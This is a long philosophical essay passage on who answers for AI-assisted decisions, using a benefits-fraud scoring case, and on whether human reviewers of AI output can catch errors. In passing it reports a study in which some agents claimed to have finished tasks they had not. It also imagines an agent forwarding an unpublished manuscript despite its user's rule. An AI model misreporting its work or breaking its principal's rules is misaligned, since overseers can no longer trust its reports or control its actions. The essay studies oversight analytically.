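The tracking condition resembles Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process behind an act respond to reasons. If the family sends in a payslip that disproves the suspicion of fraud, the recommendation should change. This doesn't require anyone to control each result. But a system could respond to all the right reasons and still fail the tracing condition, for example if the engineers who understood it had left and the agency's staff knew only how to switch it on.

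A system must also respond to reasons at the right distance from the action. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish near reasons, such as a reason to brake now, from distant ones, such as the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car can brake, merge and give way correctly at every moment and still fail to follow that plan. Similarly, the fraud model may take account of every payslip and still fail to serve parliament's main purpose, which was to keep families in their homes, because its designers set it to catch as many cheats as possible.

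Veluwenkamp adds that the system should track the reasons people ought to act on, not just those that move them. But some of these reasons may apply to everybody, and a system that responds to them isn't under any particular person's control. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons come with a person's role. For example, everyone may have some reason to want honest families paid, but the head of the agency has a duty to see that they are.

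### When there is no single decision

The benefits officer at least has a moment when she can refuse. The user of an AI agent may have no such moment, because the agent acts without approval at each step. Baum and colleagues give the example of a secretary agent that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour. She would save no time if she approved every action, but if she only looked at overall patterns now and then, she might not find a problem until after it had caused harm.

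They propose that she exercise much of her control in advance by writing what they call a normative agenda. It sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a question, and when it must hand a matter back to her, which is called escalation. For example, the agent might have to stop and ask when it is very uncertain or the situation is new to it. Training, limits built into the agent, and outside safeguards such as monitoring software are supposed to make the agent follow the agenda.

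She then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Each meeting it declined that week may have been reasonable to decline, yet most of the refusals may have gone to students who needed supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Or the agent may have sent an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, with a plausible reason each time. She might not have thought to write down that students come first until she saw the pattern.

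For this to work, she must be able to state reasons that allow exceptions, check the agent's record against them, and make changes that take effect quickly. Explanations that only machines can read would not be enough, however many there are. Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways the process can fail. In the table, the provider is the company that supplies the agent.

| Failure | Example | Who answers |
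|---|---|---|
| Specification | The group leader does not tell the agent that students' requests for supervision matter more than routine ones | The group leader |
| Translation | She states this priority and its exceptions, but the system cannot represent them or does not pass her changes on to the agent | The provider |
| Compliance | The system contains her rule against sharing unpublished work, but the agent forwards a manuscript anyway | The provider |
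| Inspection | Nobody compares what the agent did with the agenda | The group leader if she skipped the check, or the provider if the records were unusable |

If the group leader was careless in writing or checking the agenda, she may also be to blame. Translation and compliance failures can be harder to judge, since they may look like ordinary malfunctions that are not clearly anyone's fault. Baum and colleagues find compliance failures especially well documented, citing a study in which Shapira and colleagues tried to make working agents misbehave and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported completing a task when they had not.

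A harm can also occur when nothing in the table has gone wrong. Suppose a confidential draft leaks through an interaction that nothing in the agent's past behaviour suggested. Shoemaker holds that a person can answer for a harm only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody can respond to a danger she could not foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she decided what precautions to take against leaks in general. She is therefore strictly answerable for the leak if her role required her to guard against leaks. She is not to blame, however, if she can justify her agenda or excuse what it left out.

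This account fits the group leader better than it fits a government. Suppose the benefits agency replaced its score with an agent that writes to claimants, asks for documents and suspends payments. Each request for another payslip might be reasonable on its own, but families with irregular work might get one every month until they gave up. Someone would have to set the agent's priorities and look for such patterns. But Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents. They leave out cases where an institution or several people are in charge, or where agents negotiate with one another, so they do not settle how a minister, an agency head and a supplier should divide the work.

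They also worry that the process could create an illusion of control. An organisation might write agendas, hold inspections and file revisions without changing anything. They believe their conditions would make such "oversight theatre" easier to recognise, but do not claim to prevent it. Someone outside the organisation would probably have to recognise it, since those taking part have little reason to expose it.

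Another objection concerns moral luck, which is luck that affects how we judge someone. Two group leaders might write equally sensible agendas, but only one might meet a case that her agenda does not cover. Baum and colleagues accept that their approach changes the role of luck without removing it. They argue that the unlucky leader's agenda was not necessarily faulty and that both leaders were answerable for their agents all along. Luck affects whether a leader can justify what happened, needs an excuse, or is open to blame. This is a reasonable defence, although in practice only the unlucky leader will face a student's complaint.

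The approach also takes a lot of time, and an employer's rules may limit what the group leader can put in the agenda. The people affected need a recognised right to question her and the means to use it. Baum and colleagues think AI systems do not yet seem to meet their technical conditions in any demanding sense. They conclude that organisations should put off using high-risk agents if proper oversight requires meeting those conditions.

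### What is left of the gap

In the careful agency, the head who chose the score and the others who contributed owe the family an answer, but perhaps nobody deserves blame. Matthias and Sparrow are right about that, but the responsibility gap is narrower than they feared because the family still has people to question. Critics who think a serious harm calls for punishment will still find this inadequate, though Königs would reply that punishing a careful person would be worse.

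Even when it is clear who must answer for a decision, the decision may remain unexplained. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the usual concept of a responsibility gap defective and recommends replacing it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also divide the responsibility gap into several problems. Both Kiener and Baum et al. hold that a person can be answerable without being able to give a detailed technical explanation. The head of the agency could therefore answer to the family without explaining their score.

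## Responsibility for organisations, for AI systems, or without blame

Himmelreich, Kiener and Baum look for humans who can answer to the family in the benefits case. But the letter that stopped the payments came from the agency, and the family might reasonably say that the agency wronged them. Some philosophers think this could be literally true, and that an AI system could be responsible in much the same way. Others doubt that anyone deserves blame at all.

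### The organisation as the responsible party

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List takes an example from Pettit. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry concluded that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. List and Pettit think the company itself was responsible.

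That is possible only if a company is an agent in its own right. Economists and political scientists explain what firms and states do by attributing beliefs and goals to them, and List argues that they could not make sense of it otherwise. He takes this as a provisional reason to think that such groups really have beliefs and goals, just as the success of theories of gravity is a reason to think that gravity is real. The argument does not cover the pedestrians on a street, because treating them as one agent explains nothing.

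Pettit uses an example about voting to argue that a company's decisions are not just its members' decisions. Three people own and run a small company, and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy equipment that protects them from electric shocks. They agree that they should buy it if the danger is serious, the equipment would work, and they can bear the loss.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the equipment work? | Can they bear the loss? | Should they buy it? |
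|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the members vote only on the purchase, they reject it unanimously. But a majority accepts each reason for buying the equipment, so the company could not give a consistent explanation for refusing. It can avoid the contradiction by voting on the three separate questions and letting the answers settle the purchase, though it will then buy equipment that no member thinks it should buy. List cites formal results showing that groups that want consistent views cannot always let the majority decide each question separately.

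A board of three could adopt the fraud score in the same way, after separate majorities find that the score is accurate, that appeals work well and that the savings are large enough. If the family asked the members why they supported the score, each could truthfully say that she had not supported it.

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä deny that this makes a group independent of its members. The owners want their company to be consistent, so they choose a procedure that sometimes overrules them. They also give the company its purpose, and it can act only when some of them act for it. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that the members control the group and that it would be unfair to hold the group morally responsible in its own right.

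Their argument is convincing for three owners who chose the procedure together. It is weaker for a large agency, where the people who designed the procedures may have retired and a new officer cannot change the procedures or the agency's purpose. She knows what she is doing when she approves a file, but she does not control the policy.

List argues that an organisation and its members can be responsible together, so holding the agency responsible need not excuse its staff. In his view, members share responsibility if they knowingly and willingly carried out the act, authorised it, or designed the organisation that produced it. The head of the agency authorised the score, so she would be responsible alongside the agency. An officer who had no way of spotting the error may have contributed to it without sharing responsibility.

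List wants to hold organisations responsible partly because their members' responsibility may add up to less than the harm seems to call for. But if Kiener is right that each contributor can be answerable for the whole harm, there is no shortfall for the organisation to fill. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* goes further and argues that corporate moral responsibility serves no desirable end that society could not achieve without it, and that it conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society.

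Organisations do have the practical advantage that they last. A benefits agency can apologise to a family and repay them twenty years later, when everyone who handled the file has left. To do this well, it has to be able to respond to criticism. Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are "conversable", meaning that others can reason with them. List proposes that regulators license powerful organisations only if those organisations have procedures for making moral judgements and acting on them. Regulators could also require them to have enough money or insurance to pay for any harm they cause.

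A public agency is harder to punish than a company. A fine on a company costs its owners money, but a fine on the benefits agency would come out of public funds, perhaps including the money for benefits. Parliament would do better to change the agency's powers or replace its leaders.

### AI systems as responsible agents

List thinks of a company as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. A company can act only if some of its members do, whereas an AI system may need no human participation once it is running. If a company can be responsible for something that none of its members is fully responsible for, he sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not be responsible too.

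Wanting to avoid a responsibility gap doesn't make a system responsible, any more than it makes a hurricane responsible. For an AI system to be responsible, List requires it to have moral judgement, knowledge and control, a version of Pettit's three conditions. He considers two ways of building the ability to judge. Developers could program moral rules into the system, which would make its behaviour easier to verify in advance, but the rules are very hard to write down. Or they could train it on examples of good decisions, which may bring it closer to human judgement but makes its behaviour harder to verify.

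List wrote in about 2021, when few people could argue with an AI system about a decision. Anyone can now object to a language model's recommendation and receive a relevant reply. List also requires the system's judgements to guide its actions. An AI agent managing benefits might agree that the evidence against a family is too weak and still stop their payments. Even a system that acted on its judgements would lack the necessary knowledge if the agency gave it only the score, and would lack control if the agency required it to follow the score.

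Someone would also have to be able to do something about a bad answer. A court could make the system pay from its own funds or insurance, and developers could retrain it, but Bryson and Sparrow would not count either as punishment unless the system minded. List does not think an agent has to be conscious to be responsible. If he is right, an AI system could be responsible for a harm even if nothing a court did to it would hurt it.

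In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended that the European Commission explore a legal status for the most advanced robots as "electronic persons", who would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. Digital humanists reject this idea, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey suspected that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. List replies that legal personhood for companies does not absolve their directors. He would give AI systems legal rights only if this served the interests of beings who matter for their own sake, such as humans, and he suspects it does not while the systems' abilities are limited.

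Lawyers have made similar replies. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, argues that people construct legal responsibility, so lawmakers can hold an AI system responsible together with the people or companies behind it. The law review article *Robot Criminals* makes the same point about criminal liability and adds that prosecuting a robot might help identify the people at fault.

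These replies show that the law could hold both responsible, but a badly written law might not. Suppose a company puts its riskiest AI agent into a separate legal entity with very little money. People harmed by the agent could win in court and still receive nothing. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring insurance and keeping the company liable. But if the company remains fully liable, it is unclear what the victims gain from the system's legal status.

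Legal status would be more useful for an agent with no identifiable owner, like the share-trading agent in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. That paper treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that society can assign separately. A court could then seize the agent's money without first deciding whether the agent is conscious.

For owned systems in high-stakes settings, List would let regulators accept a human or corporate representative who takes over full responsibility. A company might be tempted to create a moral crumple zone by appointing someone junior with no power over the system, so the representative should at least be able to switch it off.

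### Whether a machine's history matters

Hakli and Mäkelä suppose that a robot has every ability that moral agency requires, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection on its own values. They argue that it might still not be responsible, because of how it came to have those abilities. Their case against robot responsibility therefore doesn't depend on robots lacking an ability that engineers might add to a later model.

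They rely on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works twelve hours a day at philosophy because she loves it. Beth is just as talented but prefers a more varied life, and has thought carefully about why. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new values when she reflects on them. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way.

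Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is in Beth's position. It may learn a great deal for itself, but it needs a goal before it will do anything, including learn, and its engineers supply that goal. For example, a system trained by reinforcement learning needs a reward function to maximise. The robot cannot get rid of this goal, which shapes everything it learns.

People do not choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä accept this but think it matters how a person is shaped. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After years of killing, he rejects those values and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could do the same. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they extend the discussion to groups made up of people and robots.

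The comparison with Beth is weak because the brainwashers destroyed values she had chosen, whereas a new robot has no earlier values to lose. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that values can be compelled even if an agent has had them from the start and nobody put them there deliberately. But evolution may have compelled some human values too, such as parents' love for their children, which few could give up if they tried. Hakli and Mäkelä have to explain why such people are still responsible. It is also unclear whether a trained language model still pursues the reward its developers used, although they certainly shaped whatever values it has.

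Ordinary practice may not require so much autonomy. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin examines how people actually hold one another responsible. In later work, Gogoshin concludes from this that a responsible agent must respond to praise and blame but need not act for moral reasons. A driver who keeps to the speed limit only to avoid a penalty is a responsible agent by this standard. An AI system that reliably changed its behaviour when people objected might come close to meeting it.

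### If future systems qualify

Even if an AI system met every condition, the people who used it would still have to answer for choosing and supervising it, as a manager does for an officer. The system's makers might have a better excuse for its individual decisions, however. List, like Sparrow, compares the makers to the parents of adult children.

The system would also need authority to decide. A judge visiting from another country is a responsible agent, but she has no authority to stop a British family's benefits. If the system held public office, someone answerable to voters would have to be able to remove it. Deleting one copy would achieve little if an identical copy took over.

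Removal might also be a serious matter for the AI system itself. List thinks an agent can be responsible without mattering morally for its own sake, and a company may be one example. But he thinks an AI system might have rights of its own if it became conscious. An agency could not then switch it off as casually as it would cancel a software licence. He considers this very hypothetical at present.

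### Tragic choices

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks it can be an advantage that machines are not responsible. He has in mind choices where two moral duties conflict and neither clearly outweighs the other. For example, a doctor may have time to save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both, so she fails one of them whatever she decides.

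Some philosophers deny that such dilemmas exist, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Danaher answers with a comparison from Bernard Williams. If a man believes he married on a Friday and discovers it was a Saturday, he drops the false belief. If he wants to spend the summer in Aruba but also in New York, and chooses Aruba, he may still wish he had gone to New York. Williams thought moral conflicts resemble the second case. The doctor's duty to the patient she could not save therefore leaves her with regret, even if she chose well.

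People can avoid this burden by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, or by asking someone else to decide, who then has to bear it. Danaher mentions Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that others do not have to. A machine can decide without distress, but that helps only if people do not insist on finding a human to blame. Danaher therefore thinks we should sometimes welcome the responsibility gap.

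He limits this to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions. The benefits officer's decision is not tragic in his sense, because there is a correct answer to whether the family lied. Deciding how many honest families the agency may wrongly accuse to catch more fraud is closer to a tragic choice.

Ezio Di Nucci argues that managers who let a machine divide a hospital's budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when any way of dividing the money would leave somebody with a complaint. He compares this to two farmers asking an arbitrator to divide a field and accepting the verdict. He adds that if the choice is truly tragic, it would have been unfair to blame the managers anyway. But unlike the farmers, the patients may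 never have agreed to the arrangement, and they can still ask the managers why they used the machine.

Danaher's argument could also give companies an excuse. Rubel and colleagues accuse Facebook of "agency laundering" because it pointed to the complexity of its algorithm when advertisers were able to target antisemites. Danaher wants people to discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before anyone delegates it. A review in the online law journal Jotwell notes that he is more concerned with moral responsibility than with legal liability. He suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people for serious harms that nobody expected.

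Some defenders of algorithms think algorithms make hard choices more visible, since programmers must state exactly how to balance one kind of fairness against another. Danaher accepts that this can happen, but sometimes prefers a system that hides how it weighs the options. This preference is difficult to defend for public spending, because citizens cannot challenge priorities that nobody can state. A committee could instead publish its priorities and let software apply them to each case. No doctor would then have to choose between two patients at the bedside, and the public could still question the committee.

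### Giving up deserved blame

In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) asks whether the system of praise and blame that AI supposedly threatens is worth saving. Gogoshin criticises "basic desert", the idea that a person who knowingly does wrong deserves blame just for that, whether or not blaming her does any good.

Sceptics such as Derk Pereboom, Gregg Caruso and Bruce Waller deny that anyone deserves blame in this sense. They argue that people don't choose the genes and upbringing that ultimately shape their decisions, and that chance, if it also plays a part, gives them no more control. Pereboom argues from stories of manipulation much like Beth's. If Beth is not responsible because other people secretly instilled her values, he sees no relevant difference between her and people whose values come from causes they controlled no more than she did. Followers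 of Strawson would reply that blame depends on whether ordinary excuses apply, not on control over one's whole history.

Gogoshin argues mainly that blame does harm, and does not take sides on free will. Hanna Pickard found that blame makes it harder for people with addictions to change their behaviour. Other research suggests that blame can weaken people's motivation to act morally, because they learn to avoid criticism instead of avoiding harm. Poorer offenders often cannot make amends, and then face more blame for failing to.

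To show that there is an alternative, Gogoshin repeats Waller's account of Toyota. In its early years, managers dismissed assembly-line workers for mistakes, so workers hid problems and cars left the factory with several defects. Toyota later treated each mistake as a sign of a deeper problem and valued the workers who reported it. Quality improved greatly. Waller says that errors in air traffic control also fell sharply after a similar change.

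These examples support a less punitive approach to mistakes, but they do not show that blame caused the trouble. Toyota also began to investigate problems properly and listen to its workers, which might have helped even if managers had still blamed some of them. A worker who admits to fitting a part badly also differs from an official who knowingly hides an error rate.

For AI, Gogoshin wants people to take control before anyone deploys a system. Everyone with a legitimate stake should know what the system does and how often it fails, and should consent to its use only if it is needed and serves the public interest. In the benefits case, this would mean consulting claimants and officers before the agency started using the score. Gogoshin leaves open exactly who has a legitimate stake and how to measure need, although these would probably be the main points of dispute.

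### What democratic accountability needs

Sceptics would keep much of what people want from responsibility. Pereboom aims to protect people from future harm, repair relationships and help wrongdoers improve, and he would replace resentment with sorrow or disappointment. Caruso compares detaining a dangerous offender to quarantining someone with an infectious disease, who has done nothing to deserve confinement. Parliament could similarly dismiss an agency head who keeps ignoring complaints, because claimants are not safe while she stays. Gogoshin also accepts that some forms of answerability survive the sceptics' arguments, so officials could still have to explain themselves.

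Elections do not depend on basic desert either. Voters can remove a minister because they expect someone else to do better, without showing that she deserves to lose. To improve government, a parliamentary committee can also question officials, order them to repay a family and change the rules.

However, desert also protects innocent people. Suppose dismissing the benefits officer, who did nothing wrong, would restore public confidence in the agency. If only the effects of dismissal matter, the agency has a reason to dismiss her. Sceptics can add a rule against using people in this way, and Caruso's approach permits no more restriction than public safety requires. Such a rule would matter especially for AI-assisted decisions, because institutions are already tempted to blame whoever worked most closely with the system.

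The family may also want someone to say publicly that an official wronged them. A sceptic can agree that the decision was wrong and that a particular official made it, while denying that the official deserves to suffer for it. A tribunal could publish such a finding and name the official. People who believe in retribution would still think the official should suffer, but it is hard to see why democratic government would need that.

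A no-blame system can also fail if officials describe every error as systemic and nobody fixes the system. Toyota's managers had the duty and the power to act on what workers told them. The benefits agency would need a named person with the same duty, and parliament would need the power to replace that person if reports piled up unread.

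## Can human reviewers know enough and control enough?

Most of the writers discussed so far agree that it is unfair to hold someone responsible for a decision she could neither understand nor influence. They disagree about whether people who review AI recommendations are in that position. Schmitz and Bryson think officials can usually check a system's output, whereas Yeung fears that overseers will be figureheads who take the blame. Experiments can help because researchers can give people a computer's advice and count how often they follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right.

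### Too much trust and too little

The best-known worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, mentions this bias by name. In a policy brief on the Act, Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants failed to identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations.

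Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found a different problem, selective adherence, which is the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. They showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants who believed the prediction came from an algorithm followed it no more readily than those who believed it came from a human expert. In another experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers did not find this effect when they repeated the design with Dutch civil servants shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more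 alert to discrimination.

A benefits officer with this tendency would check the score carefully for families she sympathises with and approve it for the rest. She would catch some errors, but the families who most needed a second opinion would not get one.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 members of the public played job and loan applicants. They did sums against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back, so the researchers knew how well each of them had performed. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, and earned money according to how well one of their choices had done. About a third of the professionals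 decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told the professionals who had AI advice which kind it was, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals chose the applicant the AI rated higher only about 55% of the time, even when the difference in ratings was large. Choosing at random would have produced 50%. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, and those with AI advice earned no more than those without it. The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one.

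The AI's advice still affected whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women over comparable men. This difference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with either AI as without one. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

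The professionals were playing for a few euros and had no experience with the system, so real loan officers might follow good advice more often. It is more worrying that telling the professionals the score was biased made no measurable difference to how often they followed the advice, because an agency might think that such a warning meets the knowledge condition.

### What a review adds and takes away

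A review can correct a system's mistakes, but it can also spoil its correct answers. Suppose the system is right with probability *p*. The reviewer wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs and corrects a share *c* of its errors. The probability that the final decision is right is then

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

The first term counts the correct outputs that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second counts the errors she corrects. Her review improves on the system only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pf*.

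If a system is right 90% of the time, and an officer overturns 5% of its correct outputs and corrects 30% of its errors, the final decisions are right 88.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885). The agency would make fewer mistakes without her. Because the system produces nine correct outputs for every error, she would have to correct errors at more than nine times the rate at which she overturns correct outputs to improve accuracy, and here she corrects them at only six times that rate.

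The same officer would be useful with a worse system, such as the fraud score that wrongly flags one family in five, or if she reviewed only the files most likely to contain a mistake. The last row of the table assumes that a warning signal picks out 1,000 files and the system is wrong on half of them.

| What she reviews, out of 10,000 files | Right before review | Errors she corrects | Correct outputs she spoils | Right after review |
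|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every file, from a system that is 90% accurate | 9,000 | 300 | 450 | 8,850 |
| Every file, from a system that is 80% accurate | 8,000 | 600 | 400 | 8,200 |
| Only the 1,000 files with a warning, from a system that is 90% accurate | 9,000 | 150 | 25 | 9,125 |

When an officer approves every recommendation, the decisions are exactly as accurate as the system. Such complete automation bias makes the review pointless, but a review does harm only when the reviewer makes mistaken corrections. The professionals in the European experiment made this kind of mistake, repeatedly rejecting advice that would have earned them more.

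The formula counts all mistakes as equally bad, and few people would. Suppose each of the 10,000 files in the top row carries a recommendation to stop a family's payments, and the officer overrides it for 300 honest families and 450 dishonest ones. Someone who thinks that cutting off an honest family is twice as bad as paying a dishonest one should want her to review the files, even though her review makes the decisions less accurate overall.

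An agency needs to know *f* and *c* to work any of this out. It could estimate them by adding files with known answers to its officers' queues. Walter argues that organisations should use human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand, and The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* calls for compulsory testing. This seems to me the right minimum for any agency that tells the public its officers are a safeguard.

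### When the system is better than its reviewer

As AI systems improve, human reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more chances to overrule a correct answer. Medicine offers a recent example. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In this system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. According to Park (2026), in the Korean article *"Better than a doctor"*, the system solved 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians solved 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and the internet. On a set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

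These were simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not establish what would happen to patients. The physicians were also generalists, whereas hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported a similar result from an April study in *Science*, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency cases. A summary for clinicians, epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), recommends using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them prospectively.

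The formula gives a rough idea of how accurate a doctor's review would have to be, although comparing AI with doctors does not show how many of the system's mistakes she would catch. If she replaced its answer with her own whenever they disagreed, accuracy on Microsoft's hard cases would fall from 83% to 36%. If she were more selective and could solve 36% of the cases the system gets wrong, her review would help only if she replaced fewer than about 7% of its correct answers with wrong ones. Her task is also harder than the benefits officer's, because the officer can correct a wrong yes-or-no recommendation by rejecting it, while a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one.

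This doctor needs to know when to trust the system, since it makes little sense to ask her to check it by solving every case again. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) compares AI with an MRI scanner. Radiologists learn how scans go wrong, so they know the image will be inaccurate if a patient doesn't hold their breath, and they pause the scan. AI systems seldom come with such warning signs. They tend to be less reliable on cases unlike their training data, but a user often can't tell which cases those are, and a system can be wrong while reporting high confidence. The doctor may know that the system fails in 17 hard cases out of 100 without knowing whether this patient is one of the 17.

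Buijsman and colleagues report that popular techniques for explaining AI outputs have not helped users reject wrong outputs, accept correct ones or predict what a system will do next. They think better techniques may yet succeed.

Sometimes the reviewer has a fact that the system lacks. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, which uses people's medication purchases to predict whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. The purchases can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who is much worse than NarxCare at predicting addiction in general can still ask about the purchases and learn that the patient has a sick dog. Similarly, the benefits officer might find a payslip that the scoring system never received.

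What a person must know depends on the decision she is responsible for. A hospital head who adopts an AI diagnostic system should know how often it fails and with which kinds of patients. A doctor who uses it should know whether her patient is one of those kinds and whether the system is missing something important. Neither has to be better at diagnosis than the system. But the doctor will have less to add as AI systems gain access to more of a patient's history and ask more of the questions themselves.

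### Losing skills and absorbing values

People who review AI output well at first may lose that skill over time. Buijsman and colleagues collect several studies of such deskilling. Financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work without it. Auditors who had mainly used audit support systems were less able to perform audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. Doctors became less confident in their ability to diagnose patients.

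Some of this evidence is self-reported, and auditors who used the software may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Some skills can also be lost without much harm. Calculators made people worse at mental arithmetic, and most people accept that because they have calculators. The loss is more serious for a reviewer because her job is to notice when the system should not be trusted. If she loses the skill or the confidence to do that, *c* falls, and the agency may not notice until it checks her work against known answers. It would be unfair to blame her if the agency had given her no chance to practise.

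Decision support can change what people value as well as what they can do. Vicente and Matute, whose work Buijsman and colleagues discuss, gave people biased AI advice while they classified medical images. Participants made more errors in line with the bias, and still made more errors after the researchers took the AI away. Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that favoured one side. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards the model's view. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when the two conflicted.

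Crompton (2021), in *The decision-point-dilemma*, treats such influence as another problem of responsibility. Zeiser's recruiter followed a ranking based on values she had never endorsed. A benefits officer might instead come to share the system's values without noticing. If the system scores irregular income as suspicious, after eight months she may sincerely believe that casual workers tend to cheat. Her decisions would express her own judgement, even though she never chose to think that way.

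Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a change in someone's values is authentic only if she can become aware of it. People also absorb opinions from colleagues and newspapers without noticing, and we still hold them responsible for acting on those opinions. The condition is still useful to employers, because they can act on it. The agency could tell its officers what raises a score and show them how their decisions about casual workers have changed.

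### Giving reviewers a fair chance

A reviewer's most obvious need is time. The Parliament Magazine reports that the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, far too late to prevent it. Few office workers have so little time, but Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes the University of Michigan researcher Ben Green as saying that human overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review. Extra time makes a proper check possible but does not ensure that anyone makes one. The Uber driver had almost 20 minutes of uneventful automated driving in which to lose concentration.

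A reviewer also needs the authority to disagree. Doctors can formally overrule NarxCare, but those who prescribe more opioids than it advises risk being labelled as overprescribers, and may lose their licence or even face prosecution. Authority may not be enough either. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI advice, and feedback on whether their decisions had been correct.

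There is better evidence for having people make judgements independently of the AI. In breast cancer screening, two radiologists usually examine each image. Dembrower and colleagues replaced one of them with an AI system that worked separately, and referred a patient for further tests if either the radiologist or the system suspected cancer. This saved a lot of work and detected cancer more reliably. The radiologist also kept practising her skills, since she was reading images rather than correcting a machine. By contrast, one study found that the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when they let a language model write the first draft of a report.

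A benefits agency could copy the screening design if it investigated suspicions before stopping any payments. The officer would read the file before seeing the score, and the agency would investigate if either the officer's reading or the score gave cause for concern. If the agency stopped payments on suspicion alone, adding a second source of suspicion would harm more honest families.

People and AI cannot always work separately. A programmer who uses a language model to write code, for example, has to work on the same code as the model. Buijsman and colleagues recommend training to help people in such jobs keep their skills. They also propose warnings when a case looks unlike the AI's training data. These could produce the kind of gain in the table's last row, though they acknowledge that evidence for such warnings is still lacking.

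### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green thinks that governments have relied on human oversight without asking whether it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies ask of them. Second, the policies therefore make faulty and controversial algorithms look legitimate, because officials and suppliers can point to the human who is supposed to catch the mistakes. They can also blame frontline staff when something goes wrong.

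Suppose the benefits agency would not let a scoring system with a 20% error rate stop payments automatically, but buys it because officers will review every file. If those officers catch 30% of the errors, 14% of the flagged families will still wrongly lose their income. The review reduces the system's errors, but because it persuaded the agency to buy the system, more families wrongly lose their income than if the agency had refused.

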